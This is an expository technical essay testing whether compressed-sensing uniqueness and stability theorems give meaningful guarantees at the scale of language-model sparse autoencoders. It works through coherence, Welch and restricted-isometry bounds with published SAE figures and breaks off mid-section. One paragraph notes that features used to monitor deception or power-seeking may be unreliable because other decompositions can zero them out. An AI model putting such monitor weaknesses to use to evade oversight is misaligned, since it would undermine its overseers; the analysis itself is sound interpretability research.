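# Do sparse-recovery stability bounds say anything at the scale of language-model sparse autoencoders?

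## What is being bounded, and when is a bound vacuous?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a long fixed list. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs because many of these vectors have meanings that people can name. For example, one vector is active when text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and another is active when code contains a security hole.

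Sparse coding and compressed sensing, related fields of signal processing, study how to write a signal as a sum of a few elements from a large collection. Their theorems give conditions under which only one such sum exists, and further conditions under which a little noise can change it only slightly. Researchers writing about SAEs often rely on these results. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) describe a three-step route to interpretable representations, with compressed sensing as the second step. They argue that because the features are sparse, sparse coding can identify them uniquely, up to their order. That argument requires the theorems' conditions to hold, and these depend on the dimension of the signal, the size of the collection, how many elements are in use at once and how much of the signal they fail to explain. Nearly all of these numbers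 are public for real SAEs, so we can use them to calculate what the theorems guarantee in practice.

### From activations to codes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. The vector at the layer under study is the activation h. It has n entries, where n is the activation dimension: 768 for the small open model Pythia-160M, 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, 8,192 for Llama-3.1-70B. ("Length", from here on, means the Euclidean length of a vector and never the number of its entries.)

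A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that models store more than n features by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory, in which each feature has a value and a direction, and the activation is the sum of the directions multiplied by their values. Overlap causes interference, because projecting the activation onto one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Sparsity keeps this interference tolerable. For example, a model can store two features in a single dimension by writing one as a positive number and the other as a negative one. If the two are seldom active together, a decoder that clips negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, but Shi and colleagues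 note that every purely linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

An SAE tries to undo the overlap without knowing the features in advance. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

x = σ(Eh + c)

ĥ = Ax + b

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix E, adds a bias c and applies a function σ that sets most entries to zero. The result is the code x, which has N entries, k of them nonzero for a given input (papers also write L0 for k). The decoder multiplies the code by an n × N matrix A and adds a bias b, which gives the reconstruction ĥ. The columns of A are the atoms, which most SAE papers call features or latents. Training usually keeps each atom at length 1. The atoms together form the dictionary, so N is the dictionary size.

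Designs differ mainly in σ. In early SAEs it is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this form on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and trained it to minimise, for atoms of length 1,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ xᵢ

which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that pushes the coefficients towards zero. A TopK SAE can do without the penalty, since it keeps the k largest entries and discards the rest. For Google's open suite of SAEs on the Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, chose a third function, JumpReLU, in which every atom has its own threshold and training penalises the number of entries that clear it. Standard versions of all three produce codes without negative entries.

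Subtract the bias b from the activation, and what remains is the model that the theorems treat:

h = Ax + e

Here x is sparse and e is the residual, the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct, which need not resemble random noise. The encoder does not appear in this equation. The theorems concern the codes that could account for h, and an encoder that makes only one pass over the activation may not find the best one.

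### Uniqueness, stability and the dictionary

If the dictionary is given and the residual is zero, a uniqueness theorem guarantees that no other code that is just as sparse produces exactly the same activation, as long as the sparsity k is below a limit called the uniqueness threshold. Once k reaches that threshold, the theorem no longer guarantees this.

Real activations always leave a residual, so exact uniqueness is of limited use by itself. Stability theorems cover the noisy case. In a typical one, x and x′ are two k-sparse codes that both reconstruct h to within a distance ε, and the conclusion is

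‖x − x′‖ ≤ C ε

The factor C is the stability constant. If C is 2 and the residual is tiny, the two codes are nearly identical, but the inequality may allow codes that have nothing in common if C is 50 or the residual is large.

Both kinds of theorem assume the dictionary is known, but an SAE has to learn it. A guarantee for the dictionary therefore has to show that enough activations determine A up to the order and signs of its atoms. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs, on unlimited data from the same source, end with nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes after the atoms are reordered and their signs matched. The paper also proves that agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the codes. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative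 that reconstructs the activations equally well but activates different atoms on some of them.

The classical results are mostly worst-case guarantees, which cover every k-sparse code and every noise vector of a given length. A typical-case guarantee holds with high probability for random codes, noise or dictionaries. It can apply in a much wider range of settings, but it requires an assumption about what is typical.

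### Coherence and restricted isometry in the plane

Whether a guarantee applies depends on how the atoms lie relative to one another. Coherence and the restricted isometry constant are the usual measures of this, and three atoms in the plane (n = 2, N = 3) are enough to show both:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1), a₃ = (0.71, 0.71)

Coherence, μ, is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. The first two atoms are perpendicular, but the third makes an angle of 45 degrees with each of them, so μ = 0.71. Coherence is easy to compute because it only requires comparing pairs of atoms.

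The restricted isometry constant δₛ concerns groups of atoms. It is the smallest δ for which

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

holds for every code x with at most s nonzero entries. In words, decoding a sparse code must roughly preserve its length. For s = 2 this adds nothing to coherence: a pair of unit atoms with cosine c can stretch or shrink the squared length of a code by a factor between 1 − |c| and 1 + |c|, so δ₂ always equals μ, here 0.71. At s = 3 the difference appears. The code (1, 1, −1.41) has length 2 and decodes to the zero vector, so δ₃ = 1, and at that value a dictionary can lose a code completely.

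Nobody can check every group of atoms in a large dictionary. Compressed sensing avoids this problem because its practitioners build the matrix themselves and can fill it with random numbers whose behaviour they understand. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) devotes two chapters to designing matrices this way. An SAE's dictionary is instead learned in training, so its geometry depends on the data and the loss function.

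The same three atoms show how the guarantees fail. The point (1, 1) equals both a₁ + a₂ and 1.41 times a₃, so codes are not always unique once they may use two atoms. Neither code has negative entries, so the sign restriction in an SAE doesn't rule out either one. Codes with a single active atom are unique because no two of the atoms are parallel.

If the code may leave a residual, two codes with no active atom in common can fit the same activation equally well. Suppose an activation of length 1 points halfway between a₁ and a₃, at 22.5 degrees to each. Both 0.92a₁ and 0.92a₃ approximate it with a residual of length 0.38, which leaves 15% of the squared length unexplained, about what some published SAEs leave. The stability bound that follows from restricted isometry does not rule this out. Both reconstructions lie within 0.38 of the activation and hence within 0.77 of each other. The difference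 of the two codes has at most two nonzero entries, so decoding leaves it at least √(1 − δ₂) = 0.54 times as long. The bound therefore allows the codes to be up to 0.77/0.54 = 1.41 apart. They are 1.31 apart, so the bound is nearly tight.

Suppose an annotator has labelled a₁ "French" and a₃ "Canadian law". One decomposition of the activation then includes French but not Canadian law, while an equally accurate one includes Canadian law but not French. This is why stability bounds matter to interpretability researchers. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a case in which a model slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team ranked the SAE features by how strongly each was active, found a Chinese-language feature near the top, and suppressed it, which stopped the mixing. The intervention worked whether or not the code was unique. The diagnosis is more vulnerable to non-uniqueness,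 because it treats the list of active features as a fact about the model's state, and a different list might fit that state just as well.

The stakes are higher for monitoring. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content. Monitoring such a feature gives little assurance if an equally good decomposition of the same activation sets that feature to zero. Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for some uses of SAEs, because if two runs produce different candidate mechanisms, at most one can be the true one. In practice, a sizeable share of atoms differ between runs.

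### Published sizes and errors

The usual measure of the residual is the fraction of variance unexplained, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, list among the standard tests of reconstruction. It is the average squared length of the residual divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Stability bounds use lengths, without the square, so the quantity that enters them is its square root, the relative error. The difference is easy to overlook. An SAE that explains 65% of the variance leaves a residual 59% as long as the centred activation. (These are averages over tokens, and single tokens can fare better or worse.)

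The figures for current SAEs come from several sources. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, as did *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a comparison of sparse coding methods. Two papers measured the errors of released SAEs while applying them to other problems: *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) and *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026). In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on ten models to study what the error figure does not show. The SAE in the last row of the table is older, but it is still the standard example of one with tens of millions of atoms.

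| Model and SAE | n | N | k | Unexplained fraction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 768 | 4,096 | 40 | 0.17 | Nelson and colleagues |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 768 | 3,072 | 32 | 0.10 | *Beyond SAEs* |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope 2 | 1,152 | 16,384 | 10 to 150 (range of the release) | 0.12 | *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* |
| Gemma 3 4B, Gemma Scope 2 | 2,560 | 16,384 | 10 to 150 (range of the release) | about 0.14 | *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* |
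| Llama-3.2-1B, EleutherAI TopK | 2,048 | 131,072 | 32 | 0.35 | *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, TopK | 3,584 | 14,336 | 64 | 0.0004 in total, 0.33 outside one direction | Delisle and Tan |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen-Scope TopK | 4,096 | 65,536 | 100 | about 0.34 | *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, ReLU (2024) | unpublished | 33,554,432 | under 300 | at most 0.35 | Templeton and colleagues |

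The triage paper reports a "reconstruction error" in per cent, which is more likely a squared error than a relative error, given the 0.12 on the sibling Gemma model. If it were a relative error, the fractions would drop to 0.02 and 0.12. The Llama figure is for the output of one sublayer. On the residual stream, the main channel that runs through all the layers, the same paper reports 1.08, which is worse than guessing the mean activation for every token.

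Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of about 1, 4 and 34 million atoms on Claude 3 Sonnet. They reported that all three had fewer than 300 active atoms on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves a fraction of at most 0.35 unexplained. The largest SAE may do better than these limits. Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size, so n is unknown. About 65% of the largest SAE's atoms were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use.

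The Qwen-2.5-7B row looks like a near-perfect reconstruction and is nothing of the kind. In many models a few enormous entries, known as massive activations, put most of the variance along a single direction. If that direction holds a share w of the variance, the total score is a weighted average:

total = w × (fraction unexplained along the direction) + (1 − w) × (fraction unexplained elsewhere)

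An SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost exactly, so when w is near 1 the total error is tiny regardless of how well the SAE reconstructs the rest. In this case, Delisle and Tan measured 99.96% of the total variance explained, but 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across their models, SAEs with 64 active atoms left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Among released dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2 had a median error outside the direction 2.1 times the total error, so the 0.12 in the table could correspond to roughly 0.25 for the part of the activation that carries the content. For the older Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the two errors were within about 5% of each other.

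### Three reference sizes

The theorems need definite numbers, and three sets of them will serve throughout.

| Reference size | n | N | k | Unexplained fraction | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 768 | 4,096 | 40 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Medium (illustrative) | 4,096 | 1,048,576 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Large | 8,192 (assumed) | 34 million | 300 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

The small size is a real SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, and all its numbers come from their experiment. They scaled every activation to length 1 and did not divide the error by the variance around the mean. That variance is at most 1 for activations of length 1, so the unexplained fraction would be 0.17 or higher under the usual definition, which divides by it.

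No published SAE has the medium set of numbers. Its activation dimension is that of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Its width is that of the largest single-layer dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, which McDougall and colleagues put at one million. Its k = 100 comes from the less sparse SAEs in *Qwen-Scope*. The error of 0.20 is an assumption, chosen from the middle of the measured range.

At the large size, N is the published dictionary size for Claude 3 Sonnet, and k and the error are set to the least favourable values that the published limits allow. The dimension n is a guess, taken from Llama-3.1-70B. Where a conclusion depends on that guess, one should check how large n would have to be to reverse it.

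### How a guarantee comes to be empty

A guarantee is vacuous when it rules out nothing, or when nobody can tell whether it rules out anything. This can happen in four ways.

A bound can be vacuous because its conditions are impossible to meet. Three atoms in the plane have δ₃ of at least 1 whatever their angles, because three vectors in two dimensions always have a nontrivial combination that sums to zero. A theorem that requires δ₃ below 1 therefore cannot apply to any dictionary of that shape. This is a more serious problem than one trained dictionary missing a condition, which better training might fix.

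The conditions may hold while the error bound is too loose to be informative. If the task is to estimate a true code, the bound can be compared with the error from always answering with the zero code, which has a relative error of 1. An error bound above 1 is therefore no better than ignoring the activation. If the task is to compare two codes, the bound can be compared with the distance between unrelated codes of equal length. Codes with no active atom in common are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras they differ by √2, or about 1.41, times their length. For SAEs this is also the maximum distance between codes of equal length, because codes without negative entries cannot have a negative inner product. A bound of 1.41 times the length or more therefore permits every such pair. In the example of the halfway activation, the bound was 1.41 for codes of length 0.92, or 1.53 times their length. A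 stability constant of 2.4 is enough for the bound to reach 1.41 at the large reference size, and 3.4 is enough at the small size.

A theorem about learning the dictionary can also fail to apply because there is too little data. At the small size, there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms out of 4,096, while Nelson and colleagues used 512 million tokens. A theorem that needed even one activation for each choice would require more data than anyone could ever collect.

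Finally, the constants may be unknown. The main positive theorem in the same paper shows that, under its conditions, the disagreement between two SAEs shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. But it gives the size of the disagreement only as an unspecified function of the error, the sparsity, the isometry constant and the data. This is informative about the limit of perfect reconstruction, but at an error of 0.17 it gives no number to compare with 1 or 1.41, so we can't tell whether the guarantee is vacuous there.

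All the comparisons with trivial answers assume that the code is about as long as the activation. The assumption is needed because a stability theorem bounds the distance between codes by C times the length of the residual, and published errors give that length as a share of the activation, not of the code. Restricted isometry with a small δ would ensure that the code and the reconstructed part of the activation have similar lengths, but correlated atoms can make the code much longer or shorter. For example, Delisle and Tan found that on tokens with massive activations, a TopK SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active coefficients on atoms partly aligned with the dominant direction, whose other components can cancel. If m such atoms contribute equally, each with squared cosine a to that direction, then building a component of length 1 takes a code of length 1/√(ma). With a = 0.01, the code is 7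 times as long as the component for two atoms and 1.3 times as long for 63. With 63 atoms and a = 0.3, it is only 0.23 times as long. Dividing by the length of the activation therefore overstates the relative error of a long code and understates that of a short one. A bound just above 1.41 after this conversion could still exclude something for an unusually long code, but a bound of 50 would remain vacuous even if divided by 7.

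## How many active features can coherence theorems allow?

Coherence gives the most accessible uniqueness guarantee, because μ is easy to compute. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference*, restate the theorem for SAEs. If

k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

then no activation has two different k-sparse codes that both reconstruct it exactly.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose two different k-sparse codes x and x′ decode to the same activation. Their difference z = x − x′ has at most 2k nonzero entries and decodes to zero. Let zᵢ be the entry of z with the largest absolute value. Taking the inner product of Az = 0 with the atom aᵢ gives

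zᵢ = −Σ zⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩, summed over j ≠ i

The sum has at most 2k − 1 nonzero terms, each at most μ|zᵢ|. So |zᵢ| ≤ (2k − 1)μ|zᵢ|, which requires (2k − 1)μ ≥ 1. Two such codes therefore cannot exist when (2k − 1)μ < 1, which is the theorem's condition rearranged.

For the three atoms in the plane, the threshold is 1.2, so the theorem covers only codes with at most one active atom. This limit is exact in that example, because codes with two active atoms are not unique.

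Below the same threshold, two standard algorithms always recover the code, as Pfander, Rauhut and Tanner (2008) recall in *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation*. Basis pursuit finds the exact code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, and orthogonal matching pursuit picks atoms one at a time.

### The smallest coherence a dictionary can have

A large k needs a small μ, and there is a limit to how far apart N atoms can point in n dimensions. To find it, write G for the N × N matrix of inner products between atoms. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to N. At most n of them are nonzero, because the atoms have only n entries each. If n numbers sum to N, their squares sum to at least N²/n. The squares of the eigenvalues have the same sum as the squares of the entries of G, which is at most N + N(N − 1)μ². Therefore

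μ ≥ √( (N − n) / (n(N − 1)) )

This is the Welch bound. When N is much larger than n, the right-hand side is close to 1/√n, so the uniqueness threshold can't be much above (1 + √n)/2 for any dictionary.

The table puts the reference sizes into both formulas. A ceiling is the largest whole number of active features below the threshold. (The columns for random dictionaries use an estimate of μ explained further down.)

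| Reference size | Smallest possible μ | Ceiling for the best conceivable dictionary | Estimated μ, random dictionary | Ceiling for a random dictionary | Active features in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.033 | 15 | 0.21 | 2 | 40 |
| Medium | 0.016 | 32 | 0.12 | 4 | 100 |
| Large | 0.011 | 45 | 0.092 | 5 | 300 |

The guarantee's condition cannot hold at any of the three sizes, so the guarantee is vacuous. Better training would not help, because the upper limit in the third column applies to every set of N unit vectors in n dimensions.

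When N is much larger than n, certifying k active features requires an activation dimension of about (2k − 1)². For k = 100 that is 39,601, or 38,160 using the exact formula with the medium dictionary's 1,048,576 atoms. Either figure is more than nine times the 4,096 dimensions available. The small SAE would need 2,474 dimensions instead of 768. The large SAE would need about 355,000, so the conclusion would change only if Claude 3 Sonnet's true dimension were about 43 times the guess of 8,192.

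Very sparse SAEs can have a k below the ceiling. Miller and colleagues worked with an SAE on Gemma 2 2B that has n = 2,304, N = 65,536 and k = 20. The best conceivable dictionary of that shape has a ceiling of 24, so the condition is possible to meet, though this doesn't show that any SAE's dictionary comes close to meeting it.

The Welch bound is only a lower limit on coherence, and a dictionary that attains it may not exist at a given size. Known constructions come fairly close. Pfander and colleagues describe a dictionary of n² complex atoms with coherence exactly 1/√n, for any prime n from 5 upwards. SAEs use real numbers, but we can convert this dictionary by adding each atom's product with the imaginary unit, then listing real and imaginary parts as separate entries. Starting from the prime 4,093, this gives about 33.5 million real atoms in 8,186 dimensions, almost exactly the large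 reference size, with coherence at most 0.0156. The coherence theorems allow 32 active features for this dictionary. The most they can allow for any dictionary of the large size is therefore around 32 to 45, and the SAE uses up to 300.

### Random dictionaries

Nobody designs an SAE's atoms to be as far apart as possible, so a random dictionary is a useful second comparison. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. The chance that it exceeds t in absolute value is at most about 2exp(−nt²/2). There are about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number above t is at most about N²exp(−nt²/2), which falls to 1 at

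t = √(4 ln N / n)

This estimate of μ gives thresholds of 2.9, 4.8 and 5.9 at the three sizes, so the ceilings are 2, 4 and 5 active features. The estimate slightly overstates the largest cosine. With the exact distribution of the cosine, the ceilings are one higher in most draws, at 3, 5 and 6, although at the medium size this happens in only slightly more than half of draws.

The gap between random and ideal dictionaries comes entirely from the largest cosines. In a random dictionary shaped like the one Miller and colleagues used, the average squared cosine is within 4% of the lowest that any dictionary can have. But the largest cosine is more than six times the Welch bound, which lowers the ceiling on active features from 24 to 4. Miller and colleagues tried to improve SAEs by making their atoms more nearly orthogonal. They fine-tuned with a penalty on the sum of squared cosines, computed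 at each step on 1,024 randomly drawn atoms. With the strongest penalty, replacing one first name's feature with another's put the new name in the model's answer 74.9% of the time, against 62.2% without the penalty. The penalty improves interventions but does little to make the uniqueness theorem apply, because it acts on the total and the theorem depends only on the largest cosine.

### When the number of atoms starts to matter

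The dictionary size N hardly affects these results. At n = 4,096, increasing the dictionary more than a hundredfold, from 65,536 atoms to 8 million, lowers the Welch ceiling from 33 active features to 32.

This stops at n(n + 1)/2 atoms. A dictionary attains the Welch bound only if, among other things, all its pairs have the same absolute cosine. Each atom a defines a symmetric n × n matrix aaᵀ, and when the absolute cosines are all equal (and below 1), these matrices are linearly independent. The space of symmetric n × n matrices has dimension n(n + 1)/2, so a larger dictionary cannot have equal absolute cosines. Jasper, King and Mixon (2019), in *Game of Sloanes*, a survey of the best known ways to spread lines apart, give the bounds that take over from there. The strongest of them for very large dictionaries is the Levenshtein bound, which for real atoms becomes

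μ ≥ √( (3N − n(n + 2)) / ((N − n)(n + 2)) )

Levenshtein's lower bound on coherence equals the Welch bound at N = n(n + 1)/2 atoms and rises above it for larger N. For n = 4,096, that point is about 8.4 million atoms, where the ceiling on active features is 32. The ceiling falls to 28 at 10 million atoms, 23 at 17 million and 20 at 34 million.

The small and medium reference sizes are well below the switch, and the large one is just below it. With n = 8,192, the switch comes above 33,558,528 atoms, which is 4,096 more than the published dictionary has. Rounding N up to 34 million moves the large size just past the switch, but the ceiling is 45 active features under either bound. If the true n were 4,096, the ceiling would be 20.

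Other lower bounds on μ approach 1 for still larger dictionaries. *Two are better than one* (2011) gives μ ≥ 1 − 2N^(−1/(n−1)). This bound is positive only when N exceeds 2ⁿ⁻¹, which even at n = 768 is far larger than any SAE anyone will train.

### Is the threshold an artefact of the proof?

The proof assumes the worst case at every step. All 2k − 1 of the other atoms are taken to overlap with aᵢ as much as the most strongly overlapping pair in the dictionary, and their contributions are taken to add up without cancelling. A more careful argument might seem likely to give a better bound.

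If μ is all that anyone knows about the dictionary, no argument can. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantee of Regularized ℓ1-Norm Minimization and Beyond*, recount a result by Cai, Wang and Xu from 2010: there is a dictionary with μ exactly 1/(2k − 1) in which two k-sparse codes, with no active atom in common, decode to the same activation. The condition μ < 1/(2k − 1) is the uniqueness condition written the other way round. As *Compressed Sensing Matrices from Fourier Matrices* (2013) tells the history, Donoho and Huo first used it for dictionaries made of two orthonormal bases. Later stability results for noisy data needed stronger conditions, until Cai, Wang and Xu showed that the original one suffices with noise as well. (How large the error may then be is a separate question.)

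A regular simplex, the generalisation of the triangle and the tetrahedron, gives such a dictionary. In 2k − 1 dimensions, the 2k unit vectors from its centre to its corners sum to zero, and any two of them have cosine −1/(2k − 1). If k of them are reversed, the sum of the reversed vectors equals the sum of the other k, so the same activation has two codes, each with k coefficients equal to 1. Neither code has a negative entry, so the sign restriction in an SAE does not rule out either one.

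Requiring codes to be nonnegative can help in other cases. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue as three unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart. Their coherence is 0.5, so the theorem covers only one active colour. But a combination of the three vectors is zero only if all three coefficients are equal, so two different nonnegative codes can represent the same point only if one of them uses all three colours. Codes with two active colours are therefore unique as well. Any improvement of this kind depends on the signs of the cosines between vectors, which μ discards.

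The simplex has barely more atoms than dimensions, but it may still matter for SAEs because dictionaries with many more atoms can contain one. An equiangular tight frame is a dictionary that attains the Welch bound. *Equiangular tight frames that contain regular simplices* (2017) shows that any regular simplex in such a frame is one of its smallest sets of linearly dependent atoms. The simplex has 1 + 1/μ members, the fewest the coherence argument permits. *Doubly transitive equiangular tight frames that contain regular simplices* (2023) studies a highly symmetric class of these frames. So in some dictionaries with the lowest possible coherence, unique recovery fails at the smallest number of active features their coherence allows.

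With most dictionaries, codes stay unique well beyond the limit that coherence guarantees. Codes with k active atoms, of either sign, are all unique exactly when 2k is less than the spark, the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. Coherence guarantees a spark of at least 1 + 1/μ, but if the atoms are in general position, meaning that every n of them are linearly independent, the spark is n + 1. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten, 2010) gives an example with 1,000 atoms in 500 dimensions, where coherence guarantees uniqueness up to 11 active atoms and the spark raises that to 250. A random dictionary is in general position with probability 1, so at the three reference sizes its exact codes would be unique up to 384, 2,048 and 4,096 active features, far above all the sparsities in use.

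This would settle the question if activations had no residual. But general position only means that no group of atoms is exactly dependent, and a group can be so nearly dependent that a tiny residual makes two different codes indistinguishable. Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten prove stability over the whole range, but their stability constant depends on the worst group of 2k atoms. Nobody can find that group in a large dictionary, so the constant is unknown and this guarantee is vacuous too.

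There is also a setting in which the coherence ceiling marks actual failure. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study codes whose entries are all 0 or 1 and an encoder that takes the inner product of the activation with every atom, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. An inactive atom can receive a score as high as kμ from k active ones. An active atom can have its own score of 1 reduced to 1 − (k − 1)μ by the others. If both extremes occur for the same atom, its bias can separate "on" from "off" only when

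kμ < 1 − (k − 1)μ

which is (2k − 1)μ < 1 again. They prove that for every equiangular tight frame with real entries and N > n + 1, both extremes do occur for some atom, so the encoder gets some active set wrong as soon as k passes the coherence ceiling. At the reference sizes their formula gives 15, 32 and 45, provided that frames of those sizes exist.

The codes may still be unique at that point. The single pass fails, but an algorithm that searches among codes could succeed. A trained SAE's encoder directions can differ from its atoms, but this does not remove the difficulty. Shi and colleagues report a result by Garg and colleagues: to read off every k-sparse code accurately, any single linear map needs a dimension that grows almost as fast as k². Both results concern the worst code, and typical codes are easier to recover.

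### One close pair, and the Babel function

Since μ is the maximum over all pairs of atoms, a single pair of similar atoms is enough to make it large. The theorem covers codes with two active features only if μ is below 1/3. Adding an exact copy of one atom to a dictionary that easily meets this condition raises μ to 1 and lowers the threshold to 1, so the theorem no longer covers codes with even one active atom.

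Duplicating an atom does little actual damage. For codes without negative entries, the only new ambiguity is that a coefficient on the original atom can move to the copy or split between the two. Codes that use neither atom are as unique as before. If active sets were random, about 2% of codes at the small reference size would use one of the two atoms, and about 0.02% at the medium size. The ambiguity might not matter to an annotator, because both atoms would have the same label.

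The standard repair replaces the worst pair with the worst neighbourhood. For each atom, take its s largest absolute cosines with other atoms and add them up. The largest such sum in the dictionary is the cumulative coherence, or Babel function:

μ₁(s) = maxᵢ max Σ |⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩|, where the sum runs over s atoms j other than i

Ivanitskiy and colleagues credit it to Tropp. The uniqueness proof goes through with almost no change, since the sum in it is at most μ₁(2k − 1)|zᵢ|, and the condition becomes

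μ₁(2k − 1) < 1

The Babel function is at most (2k − 1)μ, so this test certifies every case the old one does, and sometimes many more. For example, if every absolute cosine in a dictionary is 0.02 except for one pair at 0.5, the old test certifies only one active feature. The new test requires 0.5 + 0.02(2k − 2) < 1, so it certifies up to 13. Without the close pair, both tests would certify up to 25.

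The repair does not raise the limits of 15, 32 and 45 for the best possible dictionary. Lu extends the Welch bound to the Babel function, showing that for small s, μ₁(s) is at least s times the Welch bound. Some atom's squared cosines with the other atoms must add up to at least the average total, and if its s largest cosines have a small sum, the remaining ones are too small to make up that total. The argument works for s up to √(N − 1), which is 64 at the small size, where the limit is reached at s = 31. The other two sizes have even more room.

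Random dictionaries gain little too, because each of their atoms has many neighbours at nearly the maximum cosine. At the medium size, the 15 largest cosines of a typical atom sum to about 1.07, so the test fails at eight active features even for a typical atom. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove more generally that for Gaussian random dictionaries, the number of atoms this criterion can handle grows no faster than √n.

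A single cluster of similar atoms can reduce the test's limit to one active feature. If an atom has three neighbours at cosine 0.4, its sum at s = 3 is 1.2, and the test certifies only one active feature for the whole dictionary. An SAE that learns separate atoms for several variants of one concept can easily contain such a cluster. Even in a dictionary of a million atoms, one such cluster removes the guarantee for every code with more than one active feature, including codes that use none of the cluster's atoms.

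## Do restricted isometry conditions reach further?

The coherence test and the Babel function both add up overlaps as if they all had the same sign. In most groups of atoms, the signs are mixed. In a random dictionary, for example, the cosines are negative about as often as positive, and their effects largely cancel. The restricted isometry constant δₛ allows for this cancellation because it measures how much a whole group of s atoms can stretch or shrink a code.

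To see how much this helps, take s random atoms and write their inner products as an s × s matrix. Its smallest and largest eigenvalues are the extreme factors by which decoding can multiply the squared length of a code on those atoms. If the atoms are perpendicular, every eigenvalue is 1. The coherence argument allows the eigenvalues to stray from 1 by (s − 1)μ, which is at least about s/√n. For random atoms, the smallest and largest are in fact close to

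(1 − √(s/n))² and (1 + √(s/n))²

so they stay near 1 as long as s is a small fraction of n.

But δₛ depends on the worst group in the dictionary, and there are roughly exp(s ln(N/s) + s) groups. The probability that a given group falls far outside its typical range shrinks exponentially in n. If n exceeds s ln(N/s) by a large enough constant factor, this probability is small even when summed over all the groups, so it is likely that none of them falls far outside its range. Restricted isometry could therefore allow the number of active features to grow like n/log(N/n), whereas coherence allows only √n. At the medium reference size, √n is 64 and n/ln(N/n) is 739.

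The figure of 739 omits a constant factor that depends on how small δ has to be, so it is not a guarantee.

### What the theorems require of δ₂ₖ

The conditions concern groups of 2k atoms, since the difference between two k-sparse codes can have 2k nonzero entries. Emmanuel Candès proved in 2008 that if

δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414

then basis pursuit, which minimises the sum of absolute coefficients, recovers every k-sparse code. Later authors raised the limit to 0.472, 0.497 and 0.5. Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, settled the matter by proving that

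δ₂ₖ < 1/√2 ≈ 0.707

is enough and that no larger constant would do. For any small ε and any k of at least 5/ε, they exhibit a matrix with δ₂ₖ below 1/√2 + ε for which basis pursuit misses some k-sparse code. Both conditions also cover noisy activations, with error constants that need a calculation of their own.

### The worst group in a random dictionary

Nobody can compute δ₂ₖ for a learned dictionary of this size, so the usual stand-in is a Gaussian matrix. Its entries are independent normal variables with variance 1/n, which gives every atom a length close to 1. This choice is favourable because, according to Bah and Tanner's *Bounds of restricted isometry constants in extreme asymptotics* (2012), large Gaussian matrices have the smallest known bounds on δ when k is well above 1.

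Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2010), in *Compressed Sensing*, worked out what happens to the worst group. They begin with a single group of s columns and write ρ for s/n. Apart from factors that matter little when n is large, the chance that its largest eigenvalue reaches λ is at most exp(nψ(λ)), where

ψ(λ) = ½ [(1 + ρ) ln λ + 1 + ρ − ρ ln ρ − λ]

At the medium size, s = 2k = 200 and ρ = 0.049. The eigenvalues of such a group typically range from 0.61 to 1.49, and the probability that the largest reaches 2 is about 10⁻⁶⁸.

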